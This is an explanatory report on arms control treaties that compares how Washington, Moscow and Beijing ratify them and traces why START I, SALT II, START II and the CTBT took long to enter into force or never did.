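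Ukraine then elected a new president, Leonid Kuchma, who took office in July. American officials made a European summit in Budapest in December their new target. On 16 November the Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT, in a vote timed with Kuchma's visit to Washington the following week in mind, according to Arms Control Today's *Ukraine accedes (finally) to NPT; opens way to START reductions*. But its resolution again described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. American and British lawyers thought they could accept this wording, but the Russian foreign ministry refused. Nobody at the US embassy or the State Department expected the Rada to vote a third time, so the Americans proposed that Kuchma attach a diplomatic note saying that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. Officials agreed on the note's text only hours before the ceremony on 5 December.

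The long wait for START I to enter into force did less harm than its length suggests, because weapons were already being removed. Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads to Russia in March 1994, nine months before the treaty entered into force, under the Trilateral Statement, which needed no ratification. By the end of 1994, all 40 heavy bombers had left Kazakhstan, along with 44 of its 104 largest missiles.

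If the United States and Russia had been the only parties, START I could have entered into force soon after 4 November 1992, about 760 days earlier than it did. But the treaty would then have left out the missiles in Ukraine, unless Russia had negotiated their removal by itself, which it tried and failed to do in 1993.

### How Moscow ratifies

In the Soviet Union, the top leaders largely approved their own treaties. The *Constitution (Basic Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* called the Supreme Soviet the highest body of state authority, but that body met only a few days a year. Its Presidium, a standing body of about forty members, ratified treaties between sessions. On 13 December 1978 the Presidium met to ratify a friendship treaty with Vietnam, 40 days after it was signed. The speakers included Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and his foreign minister, according to the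 film archive Net-Film.

The INF Treaty went through more steps. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze began the process on 9 February 1988 by recommending the treaty to Soviet legislators. The foreign affairs commissions of the two chambers later endorsed it unanimously in a joint session attended by some 20 deputies, according to Deseret News' *Supreme Soviet OKs ratification of INF treaty*. A top official said that the Kremlin should not formally commit itself before the US Senate did. The Presidium waited until 28 May, the day after the Senate's vote, to approve the treaty, although the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Soviet approval had never been in doubt.

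Since Russia adopted a new constitution in 1993, the president or the government has submitted a ratification bill to the State Duma, where it needs a majority of the 450 deputies. The bill then goes to the Federation Council, the upper house, and back to the president, who signs it and then signs the instrument of ratification. Neither house requires the two-thirds majority that the US Senate does.

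These steps can be quick. In 2021 both chambers of Russia's parliament approved a five-year extension of New START on the same day, 27 January. But a president can also delay submitting a treaty to the Duma. According to FAS, Yeltsin submitted START II on 22 June 1995, 900 days after signing it. Much of that wait was for START I, which had to enter into force first.

### How China ratifies

China's cabinet, the State Council, oversees treaty negotiations. After signature, the foreign ministry, alone or with the other ministries concerned, sends the treaty to the State Council for review. The State Council then refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify it. The president ratifies the treaty in accordance with that decision. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months, so it could approve a treaty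 within weeks of receiving it.

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature, 13 January 1993. The Standing Committee approved it almost four years later, on 30 December 1996, two months after Hungary's ratification fixed the date of entry into force. The government then waited another 116 days to deposit its instrument of ratification. It did so on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the convention entered into force. The matching dates suggest that China was waiting to see what the US Senate would do, though they don't prove it.

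China joined the Arms Trade Treaty seven years after it opened for signature. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature, and that September China's foreign minister said his country had begun the domestic procedure for joining. The Standing Committee voted to join on 20 June 2020, and China deposited its instrument of accession 16 days later. China may have seen a chance to look more cooperative than the United States while giving up little.

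China signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996. By 2000 the government had sent it to the legislature, whose Standing Committee has still not approved it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that China's delays come from strategic calculation and from disagreement between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. They give no Chinese example, but the dates are consistent with strategic calculation. The dates don't show whether disagreement also caused delays, because the agencies settle it in private. China has never concluded a two-party nuclear arms treaty with the United States, so nobody knows how its procedure would work if the United States were waiting only for China.

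### Whether authoritarian governments ratify faster

Authoritarian governments can formally approve treaties quickly, because a leader who controls the legislature has fewer people to persuade. The Soviet Presidium approved the INF Treaty a day after the US Senate's vote, and China's legislature could in principle approve a treaty in a single session.

But the approval comes only when the leader wants it. The Soviet Union delayed ratifying the NPT until West Germany had signed, although the Presidium could have approved the treaty at any time. Karlas's study of eight universal treaties found that democracies ratified sooner, which also counts against the idea that authoritarian governments are faster overall.

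Moscow usually let Washington approve two-party treaties first, so it is hard to tell from them how quickly Moscow could have acted. Its approval came one day after the Senate's for the INF Treaty, 34 days after for START I and 35 days after for New START. Going second let Moscow read the Senate's conditions before committing itself and avoid the embarrassment of approving a treaty that the Senate then rejected. Moscow also lost little time by waiting, since neither country could be bound until both were ready. START I is also a poor test of authoritarian rule, because in 1992 Russia had an assertive parliament that Yeltsin did not control.

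Kazakhstan shows that a country can complete one stage quickly and still be slow overall. President Nursultan Nazarbayev was firmly in charge, and parliament approved START I 40 days after the Lisbon Protocol, before any of the other four parties. Kazakhstan then took another 592 days to join the NPT, which Russia had made just as necessary as approving START I.

Authoritarian governments therefore probably vote on treaties faster but don't reliably ratify them faster. Their delays may also be harder for other countries to plan around. Obama could count senators and bargain with the ones he needed, but a foreign government that wants China to ratify the CTBT has no scheduled vote to aim for and may not know which official or ministry is delaying ratification.

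### Why the slowest party sets the date

A two-party treaty can enter into force only when the slower party has ratified it. If one country needs four months and the other needs ten, the treaty takes ten months. The same applies to a multilateral treaty that names the states that must ratify. Adding a required party may delay entry into force by a long time, and can speed it up only if that party's participation makes the others more willing to ratify.

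Suppose that each government takes a year on average to become ready, that it is equally likely to do so on any day, and that none of them affects the others. For *n* required governments, the average wait in years is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

Two governments would take a year and a half on average to ratify, and five would take almost two years and four months. Each total is the sum of the average gaps between ratifications. With five governments, the first ratifies after a fifth of a year on average, the second a quarter of a year later, and so on until the last, which ratifies a full year after the fourth.

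This assumes that the governments work in parallel. If one waits for another to finish, their times add up, and the countries that needed four and ten months would take fourteen in total. With the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union's wait to go second added little time because its legislators had held their hearings while the Senate held its own.

START I had a harder version of this problem. Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until Ukraine had joined the NPT, and Ukraine wanted security assurances before it gave up its claim to the nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and Britain would give those assurances only to a non-nuclear member of the NPT. In one morning in Budapest, Ukraine's President Kuchma handed over his country's accession to the NPT, he and the leaders of those three countries signed the security assurances, and the presidents of the five START I countries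 then exchanged the instruments of ratification, which brought the treaty into force.

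## Treaties that were signed and never took effect

START I took effect even though the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, broke up before it did. SALT II and START II limited the same kinds of weapons but never took effect, and the CTBT, which opened for signature in 1996, still hasn't. Washington and Moscow signed SALT II, START II and the CTBT, so the obstacles arose after signing.

### SALT II: six months of bargaining, then Afghanistan

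The Carter administration knew before the signing that it was short of votes. Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote in November 1978 that the White House had to keep the votes it had and win over 20 of 24 undecided senators. Many senators doubted Carter's judgement on defence because he had cancelled a new bomber and spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons.

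Carter needed a hawk to vouch for SALT II, and Kreps and colleagues trace his search for one. Henry Jackson, whose 1972 amendment had demanded equal limits for both sides, compared the treaty to the appeasement at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties. But Baker wanted to be president himself, and he came out against SALT II nine days after it was signed.

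That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military questions. Nunn offered his support in return for a larger defence budget. On 2 August 1979 he and two colleagues asked Carter for a real increase of at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter had requested 3 percent. He resisted going higher, partly because inflation was high and senators on the left objected to funding more weapons to get a treaty ratified. He conceded part of the increase in October and announced about 4 percent on 12 December, 177 days after the treaty was signed.

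Other events damaged the treaty while they bargained. In August, an argument inside the government about a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The brigade had been there since the missile crisis of 1962, and officials disagreed about whether it was a combat force. Kreps and colleagues draw on a history of the debate by the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who found that the dispute delayed the hearings and made the treaty lose momentum. The episode also looked like an intelligence failure, which made senators ask how well the United States could monitor Soviet missiles.

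The Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II in November 1979 by only 9 votes to 6. In December the Armed Services Committee issued a report, written by Jackson, that condemned the treaty. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan late that month, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay the debate.

The conventional view is that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of Senate approval, if it ever had any. Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close to winning approval. They report that Nunn was said to be leaning towards it, and that one conservative opponent had told the *Washington Post* "I smell ratification". Caldwell goes further and concludes that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

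SALT II was probably still alive in mid-December 1979 but short of the 67 votes it needed. The committee's vote suggests this, since only nine of its fifteen members, or 60 percent, supported the treaty, less than the two-thirds required on the floor. The same committee later approved the INF Treaty and New START by much wider margins. On 17 December, five days after Carter announced his increase in defense spending, Nunn and eighteen other senators wrote to him to complain that American military strength was still slipping relative to the Soviet Union's. Kreps and colleagues' argument about the ratification premium also fits a treaty that was close to passing better than one that had no chance. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining before anyone learned what Carter would have had to concede to win the remaining votes.

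The Senate's timing may have mattered as much as Carter's concessions. If senators had taken as long over SALT II as they took over the ABM Treaty, they would have voted on 26 August 1979, during the period when Caldwell thinks SALT II would have passed. At the INF Treaty's pace, they would have voted on 6 December, about three weeks before the invasion. At New START's pace, they would have voted in March 1980.

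Both countries largely observed SALT II's limits for several years anyway.

### START II: a treaty tied to two others

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads, a little over half of START I's limit, and banned land-based missiles that carried more than one. START II could not enter into force before START I, which Ukraine held up for the first 701 days after the signing. The US Senate consented to ratification by 87 votes to 4 on 26 January 1996, 1,118 days after the signing.

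The Duma took four more years to approve START II. Many deputies disliked the terms because Russia relied heavily on the missiles that the treaty banned and could hardly afford to replace them. They also used the treaty to protest about other events. The Duma dropped a vote planned for December 1998 after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and another the next spring after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

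START II required both countries to finish their cuts by the start of 2003, and the delay was making that impossible. In September 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that moved the deadline to the end of 2007. They also signed agreements on which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed. All of these needed approval too, so START II now depended on more votes than when it was signed.

The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000, 2,658 days after it was signed and shortly after Vladimir Putin won the presidency. But Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the agreements on missile defence. President Clinton never sent those to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the ABM Treaty rather than clarify it. President George W. Bush agreed with them and gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December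 2001. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. The Congressional Research Service describes SORT, the treaty that replaced START II, as less detailed.

START II finally failed when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, but by then it had probably been impossible to save for two years. Giving Ukraine fuel, money and assurances had been enough to meet Russia's condition on START I, but nobody had anything comparable to offer senators who thought the ABM Treaty was the problem. Russia may not have minded much, since it could keep its multiple-warhead missiles.

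### How the CTBT came to name 44 states

Diplomats negotiated the CTBT between 1994 and 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Johnson (2009), who followed the talks in Geneva from the start, gives a detailed history of them in *Unfinished Business*. A 1993 Swedish draft required 40 ratifications for the treaty to take effect, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Japan suggested ratification by any 30 states, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60.

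Britain, Russia, France and later China wanted to be sure the treaty would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of the NPT. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear rival. Johnson thinks Russia may have feared that China would stay out unless India joined. Egypt and other Arab states wanted the treaty to bind Israel.

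British officials also reasoned that if the treaty could not take effect without India, Pakistan could sign without any risk of being bound first. They expected that India, left alone outside the treaty, would then give in. Pakistan did vote for the treaty at the United Nations in September 1996, but it announced that it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean after India did.

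These governments cared about eight countries, but the treaty lists 44 because naming only the eight was awkward. Listing India, Israel and Pakistan beside the five nuclear-weapon states might have seemed to grant them the same status, which Japan and South Africa feared would undermine the NPT. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that covered only the eight without naming them, but it annoyed almost everyone. India and Israel objected that it singled them out, and some of the five disliked sharing their special status.

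The negotiators looked instead for a neutral description that would include all eight countries, but every such description also included dozens of others. The draft that Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, produced on 28 May named the 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories for the treaty. India responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring system. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the final text names the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear power or research reactors.

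Several delegations had foreseen that a holdout could block the treaty and proposed ways around this. The United States suggested that, if the treaty had not entered into force after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining requirements, provided they included all five nuclear-weapon states. Mexico replied that any of the five could still block the treaty. Australia suggested following the Latin American nuclear-free zone treaty, which let each state waive the conditions for itself, but others doubted that a shared inspection system could work if states joined at different times. Austria proposed letting ratifying states agree to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States objected that inspectors would then have no firm legal right to enter a suspected violator's territory.

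Ramaker tried again on 20 June, proposing that 75 ratifications would be enough if the listed states had not all ratified after five years. The treaty would then take effect automatically unless a ratifying state asked for a conference, which could still bring it into force by a two-thirds vote. States that disagreed could defer their own membership. Johnson calls the formula ingenious but thinks it came too late and was too complicated. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected it.

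India then refused to let the conference adopt the text. According to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*, India objected to the entry-into-force clause and to the lack of any commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to disarm by a set date. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it without India's agreement and did so on 10 September 1996. The other governments had adopted the treaty over India's objection but kept the clause that prevented it from taking effect without India. George Perkovich, an American expert on India's nuclear politics, had warned them in early June that the clause was self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign.

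It isn't clear that they had to accept such a clause. China's ambassador said other disputes could break the treaty, but did not say so of this one. Johnson also reports that a former State Department official recalled a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states conclude a treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. If so, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan. But this is one person's recollection, and Ramaker did not know of the memo. Russia and China were telling him they would reject any draft without a strict clause.

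A shorter list of required ratifiers would not have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. The requirement was mainly aimed at eight countries, and of these only Britain and France are now ratifiers. Even a list of just the five nuclear-weapon states would still be three ratifications short. The other 36 states were included mainly to avoid singling anyone out, and 33 of them have ratified.

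The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have taken effect under Australia's proposal, which required ratification by any 60 states, since 148 had ratified by the end of 2008. The United States and China would still be outside, but the treaty would bind its members and its inspectors could visit them. Some governments might have been slower to ratify if doing so had bound them at once. Russia, for example, ratified in 2000, when it could be confident that the treaty would not take effect without the United States.

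### The Senate's vote of October 1999

Clinton signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the 1997 agreements on missile defence. The missile defence agreements were also holding up START II in Moscow.

Senate Democrats spent the summer of 1999 demanding hearings and a vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Meanwhile, Republican opponents led by Jon Kyl were quietly gathering more than the 34 votes needed to defeat it. On 30 September the majority leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered a vote within two weeks. The Democrats had asked for one for so long that they could hardly refuse, and they accepted the next day. Committees had only a few days for hearings.

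The administration soon realised that it would lose the vote, and Clinton asked for a postponement. Sixty-two senators signed a letter supporting one, but the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent, so a few determined opponents could block a change. On 13 October, 1,114 days after Clinton signed the treaty, the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 18 votes short of the required two-thirds. ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy, calls it the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles.

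Opponents argued that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. More time for hearings might have answered some of these doubts, but it would have had to change many senators' minds, because only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Many of the 62 senators who wanted a delay opposed the treaty and just didn't want to reject it in public. The rushed schedule probably explains why the Senate formally rejected the CTBT instead of leaving it in committee, but not why the treaty lacked the votes.

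Two years earlier, the CWC had benefited from a fixed date that was set in the treaty itself and left months for bargaining. In this case, the treaty's opponents chose the date after counting the votes.

No president has asked the Senate to vote on the treaty again. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Democrats lost six Senate seats the next year, and he used his influence for New START instead. Donald Trump's first administration declined to seek a vote. Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not press for a vote because Republicans still opposed it.

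### What the nine missing states are waiting for

By late 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT, but it lacked ratification from nine of the 44 listed states. The table draws mainly on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010), which examined the holdouts one by one. Some of the positions it gives may have changed since then, but they are a guide to what these governments have wanted.

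| State | Signed? | What it appears to be waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Two-thirds of the Senate |
| China | Yes | American ratification |
| Russia | Yes | American ratification; it withdrew its own in 2023 to match the United States |
| India | No | Historically, a timetable for nuclear disarmament; in 2009 it suggested that American ratification could restart its own process |
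| Pakistan | No | India's signature |
| Israel | Yes | A more secure Middle East |
| Egypt | Yes | A comprehensive peace in the Middle East |
| Iran | Yes | Stronger commitments to disarm, and better regional security |
| North Korea | No | Possibly a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea |

Nine countries still have to ratify the treaty, including the United States and four others that might follow it. If the Senate consented, China and Russia would lose their stated reason for staying out, India would come under more pressure to ratify, and Pakistan would have to decide once India did. But waiting for the United States may be a convenient excuse while it shows no sign of ratifying, and we can't tell how many of these governments are sincere. Even if all five ratified, the treaty would still need Israel, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, and North Korea is the only country to have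 tested a nuclear weapon this century.

The treaty has only a weak provision for delays. If it has not entered into force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified it can call a conference on how to speed up ratification. They held thirteen such conferences between 1999 and 2023. The conferences can encourage the missing states to ratify but can't waive the requirement that they do so. A joint declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expresses regret that the missing states have made no progress "for many years".

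The delay also makes it harder to answer senators who object that cheating could go undetected. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. China denies testing. Seismic data can't settle the matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A short-notice inspection might have settled it, but the treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force. These senators therefore have reason to withhold consent, but while they do, nobody can use the treaty's best means of detecting cheating. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the United States had not tested by late September 2026.

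### The Threshold Test Ban: sixteen years late

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a similar problem, and negotiators solved it. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in July 1974. It limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Compliance was hard to verify because scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the surrounding rock. A test that seemed to be within the limit could therefore have been well over it.

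President Gerald Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, but the Senate did not vote on it for fourteen years. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations and wanted better verification before it would ratify. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. On 1 June 1990, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The Senate consented that September by 98 votes to 0, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, 193 days after the leaders signed the protocol.

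Better instruments and political change both helped save the treaty. The Cold War was ending, and the Senate had more trust in a Soviet government that let American scientists into its test site. The political change also made the technical solution possible, and either alone might not have been enough.

The CTBT's monitoring system has improved a great deal since the Senate's vote. In 2006, when the network was only 60 percent complete, 20 of its stations detected a small North Korean test, according to a comment by the head of the treaty's organisation printed with Johnson's history. The Arms Control Association says the system now works better than the negotiators expected. These improvements have not brought the treaty back to the Senate floor. Some opponents also want the United States to be free to test, and better monitoring does not address that objection.

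### Whether long waits cause failure

A war, an election or a dispute over another treaty can end a signed treaty's prospects of entering into force, and a longer wait leaves more time for this to happen. If the chance of this happening were 10 percent each year, a number invented for illustration, a treaty that needed 303 days to enter into force, as New START did, would have a 92 percent chance of surviving the wait. The chance would fall to 59 percent for a treaty that needed five years, and to about 37 percent for one that waited more than nine years, as START II did.

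SALT II fits this argument best, at least if Caldwell is right about August 1979. Senators' view of the Soviet Union changed between then and January 1980, while the treaty's terms stayed the same. START II fits the argument partly. The long wait exposed it to disputes over Iraq and Kosovo and to a new American president who opposed the ABM Treaty. But the Duma disliked START II from the beginning, and nobody knows whether a vote in 1995 would have gone better.

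The argument that waiting does harm is much weaker for the CTBT. Republican senators opposed the treaty from the start, and no particular event turned them against it while it waited. India had refused to sign before it opened for signature. The causes of failure came first and produced the long wait. This problem affects the evidence in general. Treaties with weak support tend both to wait longer and to fail more often, so part of any link between waiting and failure would appear even if waiting did no harm.

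Treaties can also survive some shocks. The Senate approved the NPT seven months after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, at the request of Richard Nixon, a new president with a hawkish reputation. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the next president was Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II. The NPT also benefited the United States whether or not it trusted Moscow, because it kept nuclear weapons away from other countries.

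Moving quickly doesn't guarantee that a treaty will take effect either. SALT II's chances collapsed within 199 days of signing. New START took 303 days to enter into force, so even at that pace SALT II would have been too late. Entry into force would have given SALT II some protection, because Carter or Reagan would have had to withdraw openly instead of leaving the treaty in the Senate. But that protection is limited, since Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty after it had been in force for almost thirty years.

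Delay reliably damages treaties whose terms contain dates. SALT II had an expiry date, so each year of delay shortened the term Carter had asked the Senate to approve. START II's deadline for cuts got so close that the governments had to negotiate a new one, and the Duma made that new agreement one of its conditions. The Threshold Test Ban didn't have this problem, because a cap of 150 kilotons was as useful in 1990 as in 1974.

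## The time before signature and after entry into force

Negotiating an arms control treaty can take years, and START I took more than nine. Treaties like START II also set their deadlines for cuts years ahead because dismantling a missile force is slow. The lag between signature and entry into force is only the middle of this process, and for New START it was less than a tenth of the time from the start of negotiations to the deadline for cuts.

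| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signature or opening for signature | Entry into force | First declarations or inspections | Deadline for full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | No inspections; each side watched by satellite | At once, for the freeze on missile launchers |
| SALT II | November 1972 | 18 June 1979 | Never | None | End of 1981, had it taken effect |
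| INF Treaty | Late 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Data on 1 June 1988, inspections from 1 July | 1 June 1991 |
| START I | June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | Main inspections from 1 March 1995 | 5 December 2001 |
| CWC | About 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | Declarations due by 29 May 1997 | Normally 29 April 2007; destruction finished on 7 July 2023 |
| CTBT | 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | Inspections only once in force | At once |
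| New START | 24 April 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | First US inspectors arrived on 13 April 2011 | 5 February 2018 |

The table leaves out the NPT, which sets no date by which the nuclear powers must disarm.

The starting dates are the least certain. NTI's *START I* gives 18 May 2009 as the date the New START talks opened in Moscow, more than three weeks later than the date used here. The choice of starting date matters much more for chemical weapons. According to a Conference on Disarmament working paper, governments discussed a complete ban in Geneva from 1961 but had no formal mandate to negotiate one until 1983. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts twelve years of negotiations before the conference adopted the text in September 1992, which puts the start at about 1980.

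### What took the negotiators so long

The INF talks lasted six years, mostly because the two governments wanted different things. In November 1981 Ronald Reagan offered to give up the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped three types of its own. The Soviet government wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, counting British and French forces in the Western total, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived. Talks resumed almost sixteen months later, in the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, but the two governments had now tied them to negotiations on long-range missiles and space weapons.

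On 28 February 1987 the Soviet Union said it would accept a separate INF agreement. The Americans presented a draft treaty four days later, and the two leaders signed the final version 279 days after that. The treaty was close to Reagan's first offer, though it also banned missiles of shorter range. Once both governments wanted much the same thing, they needed about nine months to write the treaty, even though it had the strictest verification rules in nuclear arms control up to that time. They had settled some of the principles at earlier meetings, so a treaty written from nothing would probably take longer.

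Disputes over what to count delayed SALT II. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Their governments then spent more than four years arguing over what belonged in that total, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They disagreed about cruise missiles and about whether a new Soviet bomber, which the Americans called Backfire, was a heavy bomber. According to the foreword to a monograph by Huisken, nobody could reliably work out a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by looking at it, watching its test flights or noting what carried it.

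The new president, Jimmy Carter, then reopened the main bargain. He wanted deeper cuts than Ford had accepted and spoke of "wiping the slate clean", according to the U.S. Department of State's historians. Brezhnev objected to throwing away a deal that had been hard to reach, and in March 1977 his government rejected both of Carter's proposals. The negotiators eventually put the limits on cruise missiles into a separate protocol lasting about three years and left the rest of that argument for SALT III.

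Verification also changed what the treaties banned. The United States sought a ban on the SS-16, a Soviet long-range missile, because it shared parts with the SS-20, which SALT II did not limit. American analysts would have struggled to tell which of the two the Soviet Union was deploying.

Counting rules can matter as much as the limit itself. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but the Congressional Research Service estimates that each could deploy 8,000 or 9,000 because some bomber weapons did not count. New START counted every bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) calls this rule arbitrary, but counting the weapons on board would have been worse. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none.

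### Why New START took only a year

New START's negotiators could copy much of START I. Gottemoeller (2010), in *New START*, explains that many of the verification rules came from the older treaty and that former inspectors served on both delegations. There were also fewer sites to inspect. Russia listed 35, half as many as the Soviet Union had declared under START I.

Some of the work was new because New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, while START I had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. Inspectors therefore needed a procedure for counting warheads under covers that hid their design. The negotiators also missed their deadline. START I expired four months before the new treaty was ready to sign, leaving a sixteen-month gap in inspections.

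Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation, told the journal Security Index that "mutual respect" and professionalism had helped the talks move quickly. She had an obvious reason to think well of the delegations, and relations between the two countries were also much better than in the early 1980s. But START II supports her point about experience. It too relied on START I's verification system, with a few additions, and its negotiators finished in less than a year.

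Rules inherited from earlier treaties were not always enough to produce a new one. American and Russian officials discussed a START III treaty from 1997 to 2000 but never concluded one. They began discussing a replacement for START I in 2006 or 2007, but the Bush administration wanted informal monitoring while Russia wanted a full treaty. In September 2008 Russia's foreign minister said the discussions were "not so far heading anywhere". START I's definitions saved much time only after the Obama administration accepted the idea of a full treaty in 2009.

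Formal talks usually build on earlier technical work. American officials spent nine months preparing before SALT I opened, according to the U.S. Department of State. Negotiators then spent most of the five-week first session learning what the other side thought (Russian Life, 2007). For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and studied ten treaties in detail. He found that in most cases, specialists had worked on definitions or verification for years, and sometimes decades, before official negotiations began. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for how many states had ratified them and how well those states had complied, so his study can't show how often such preparation fails.

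Preparation can also go unused for a long time. According to the Conference on Disarmament paper, written near the end of the chemical weapons talks, success had seemed within reach since the mid-1980s, but negotiators had felt real urgency only since the previous year.

Some multilateral talks move faster. In 2007 a group of states left a deadlocked UN forum to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and no veto. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that they met the deadline and that 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, so the speed came partly from going ahead without the governments that would have been hardest to persuade.

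### What began on the first binding day

The INF Treaty's obligations started at different times. From 1 June 1988, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could produce or flight-test the banned missiles. They exchanged updated lists that day, in which the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 130 sites and the United States declared 846 missiles and 31 sites. Inspectors visited every site between 1 July and 29 August, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Crews destroyed the first Soviet missile that August and the last in May 1991, a few weeks before the three-year deadline.

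The inspectors could start within a month because both governments had prepared while they waited for ratification. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, ten days before Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate. The Soviet Union held mock inspections and put up buildings for the American teams.

Other governments used the lag in a similar way. The CWC's signatories created a commission to write detailed procedures for the future inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data under START I soon after signing it and carried out some technical inspections before it entered into force. The main round of START I inspections did not begin until 1 March 1995, 86 days after entry into force. It took 120 days and covered about 70 sites in the former Soviet Union.

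New START had a tighter schedule. Each country had to start notifying the other of changes to its forces as soon as the treaty entered into force, hand over its full database within 45 days, and accept inspections from day 60, according to a fact sheet that Defence IQ reprinted.

Destroying chemical weapons took far longer than destroying missiles. The OPCW (2023), the convention's inspectorate, confirmed that workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, an American one, on 7 July 2023. That was 26 years after the CWC entered into force and 16 years after the normal deadline. An editorial from the American government broadcaster VOA says the United States needed more than 30 years to destroy its weapons safely, so it had started before the convention bound it. Faster ratification would have made the legal deadline earlier but would not have made the work easier.

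### New START from first talks to full compliance

New START has the cleanest set of dates, so its stages can simply be added up.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks | 24 April 2009 to 8 April 2010 | 349 | 349 |
| Lag | 8 April 2010 to 5 February 2011 | 303 | 652 |
| Entry into force to first US inspection team | 5 February to 13 April 2011 | 67 | 719 |
| First inspection team to deadline for the limits | 13 April 2011 to 5 February 2018 | 2,490 | 3,209 |

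The whole sequence took 3,209 days, or almost eight years and ten months. Including the unproductive discussions under Bush would add about two years.

The total that matters depends on what one wants from the treaty. Counting from the first formal talks, the two countries were bound after 652 days, and American inspectors were back in Russia after 719, a little under two years. But neither country had to meet the limit of 1,550 warheads until February 2018. Both had met it by then, and they were free to do so sooner. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so its main limits were compulsory for eight of its fifteen years. Russia suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired.

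### Bans on new activity and cuts to what already exists

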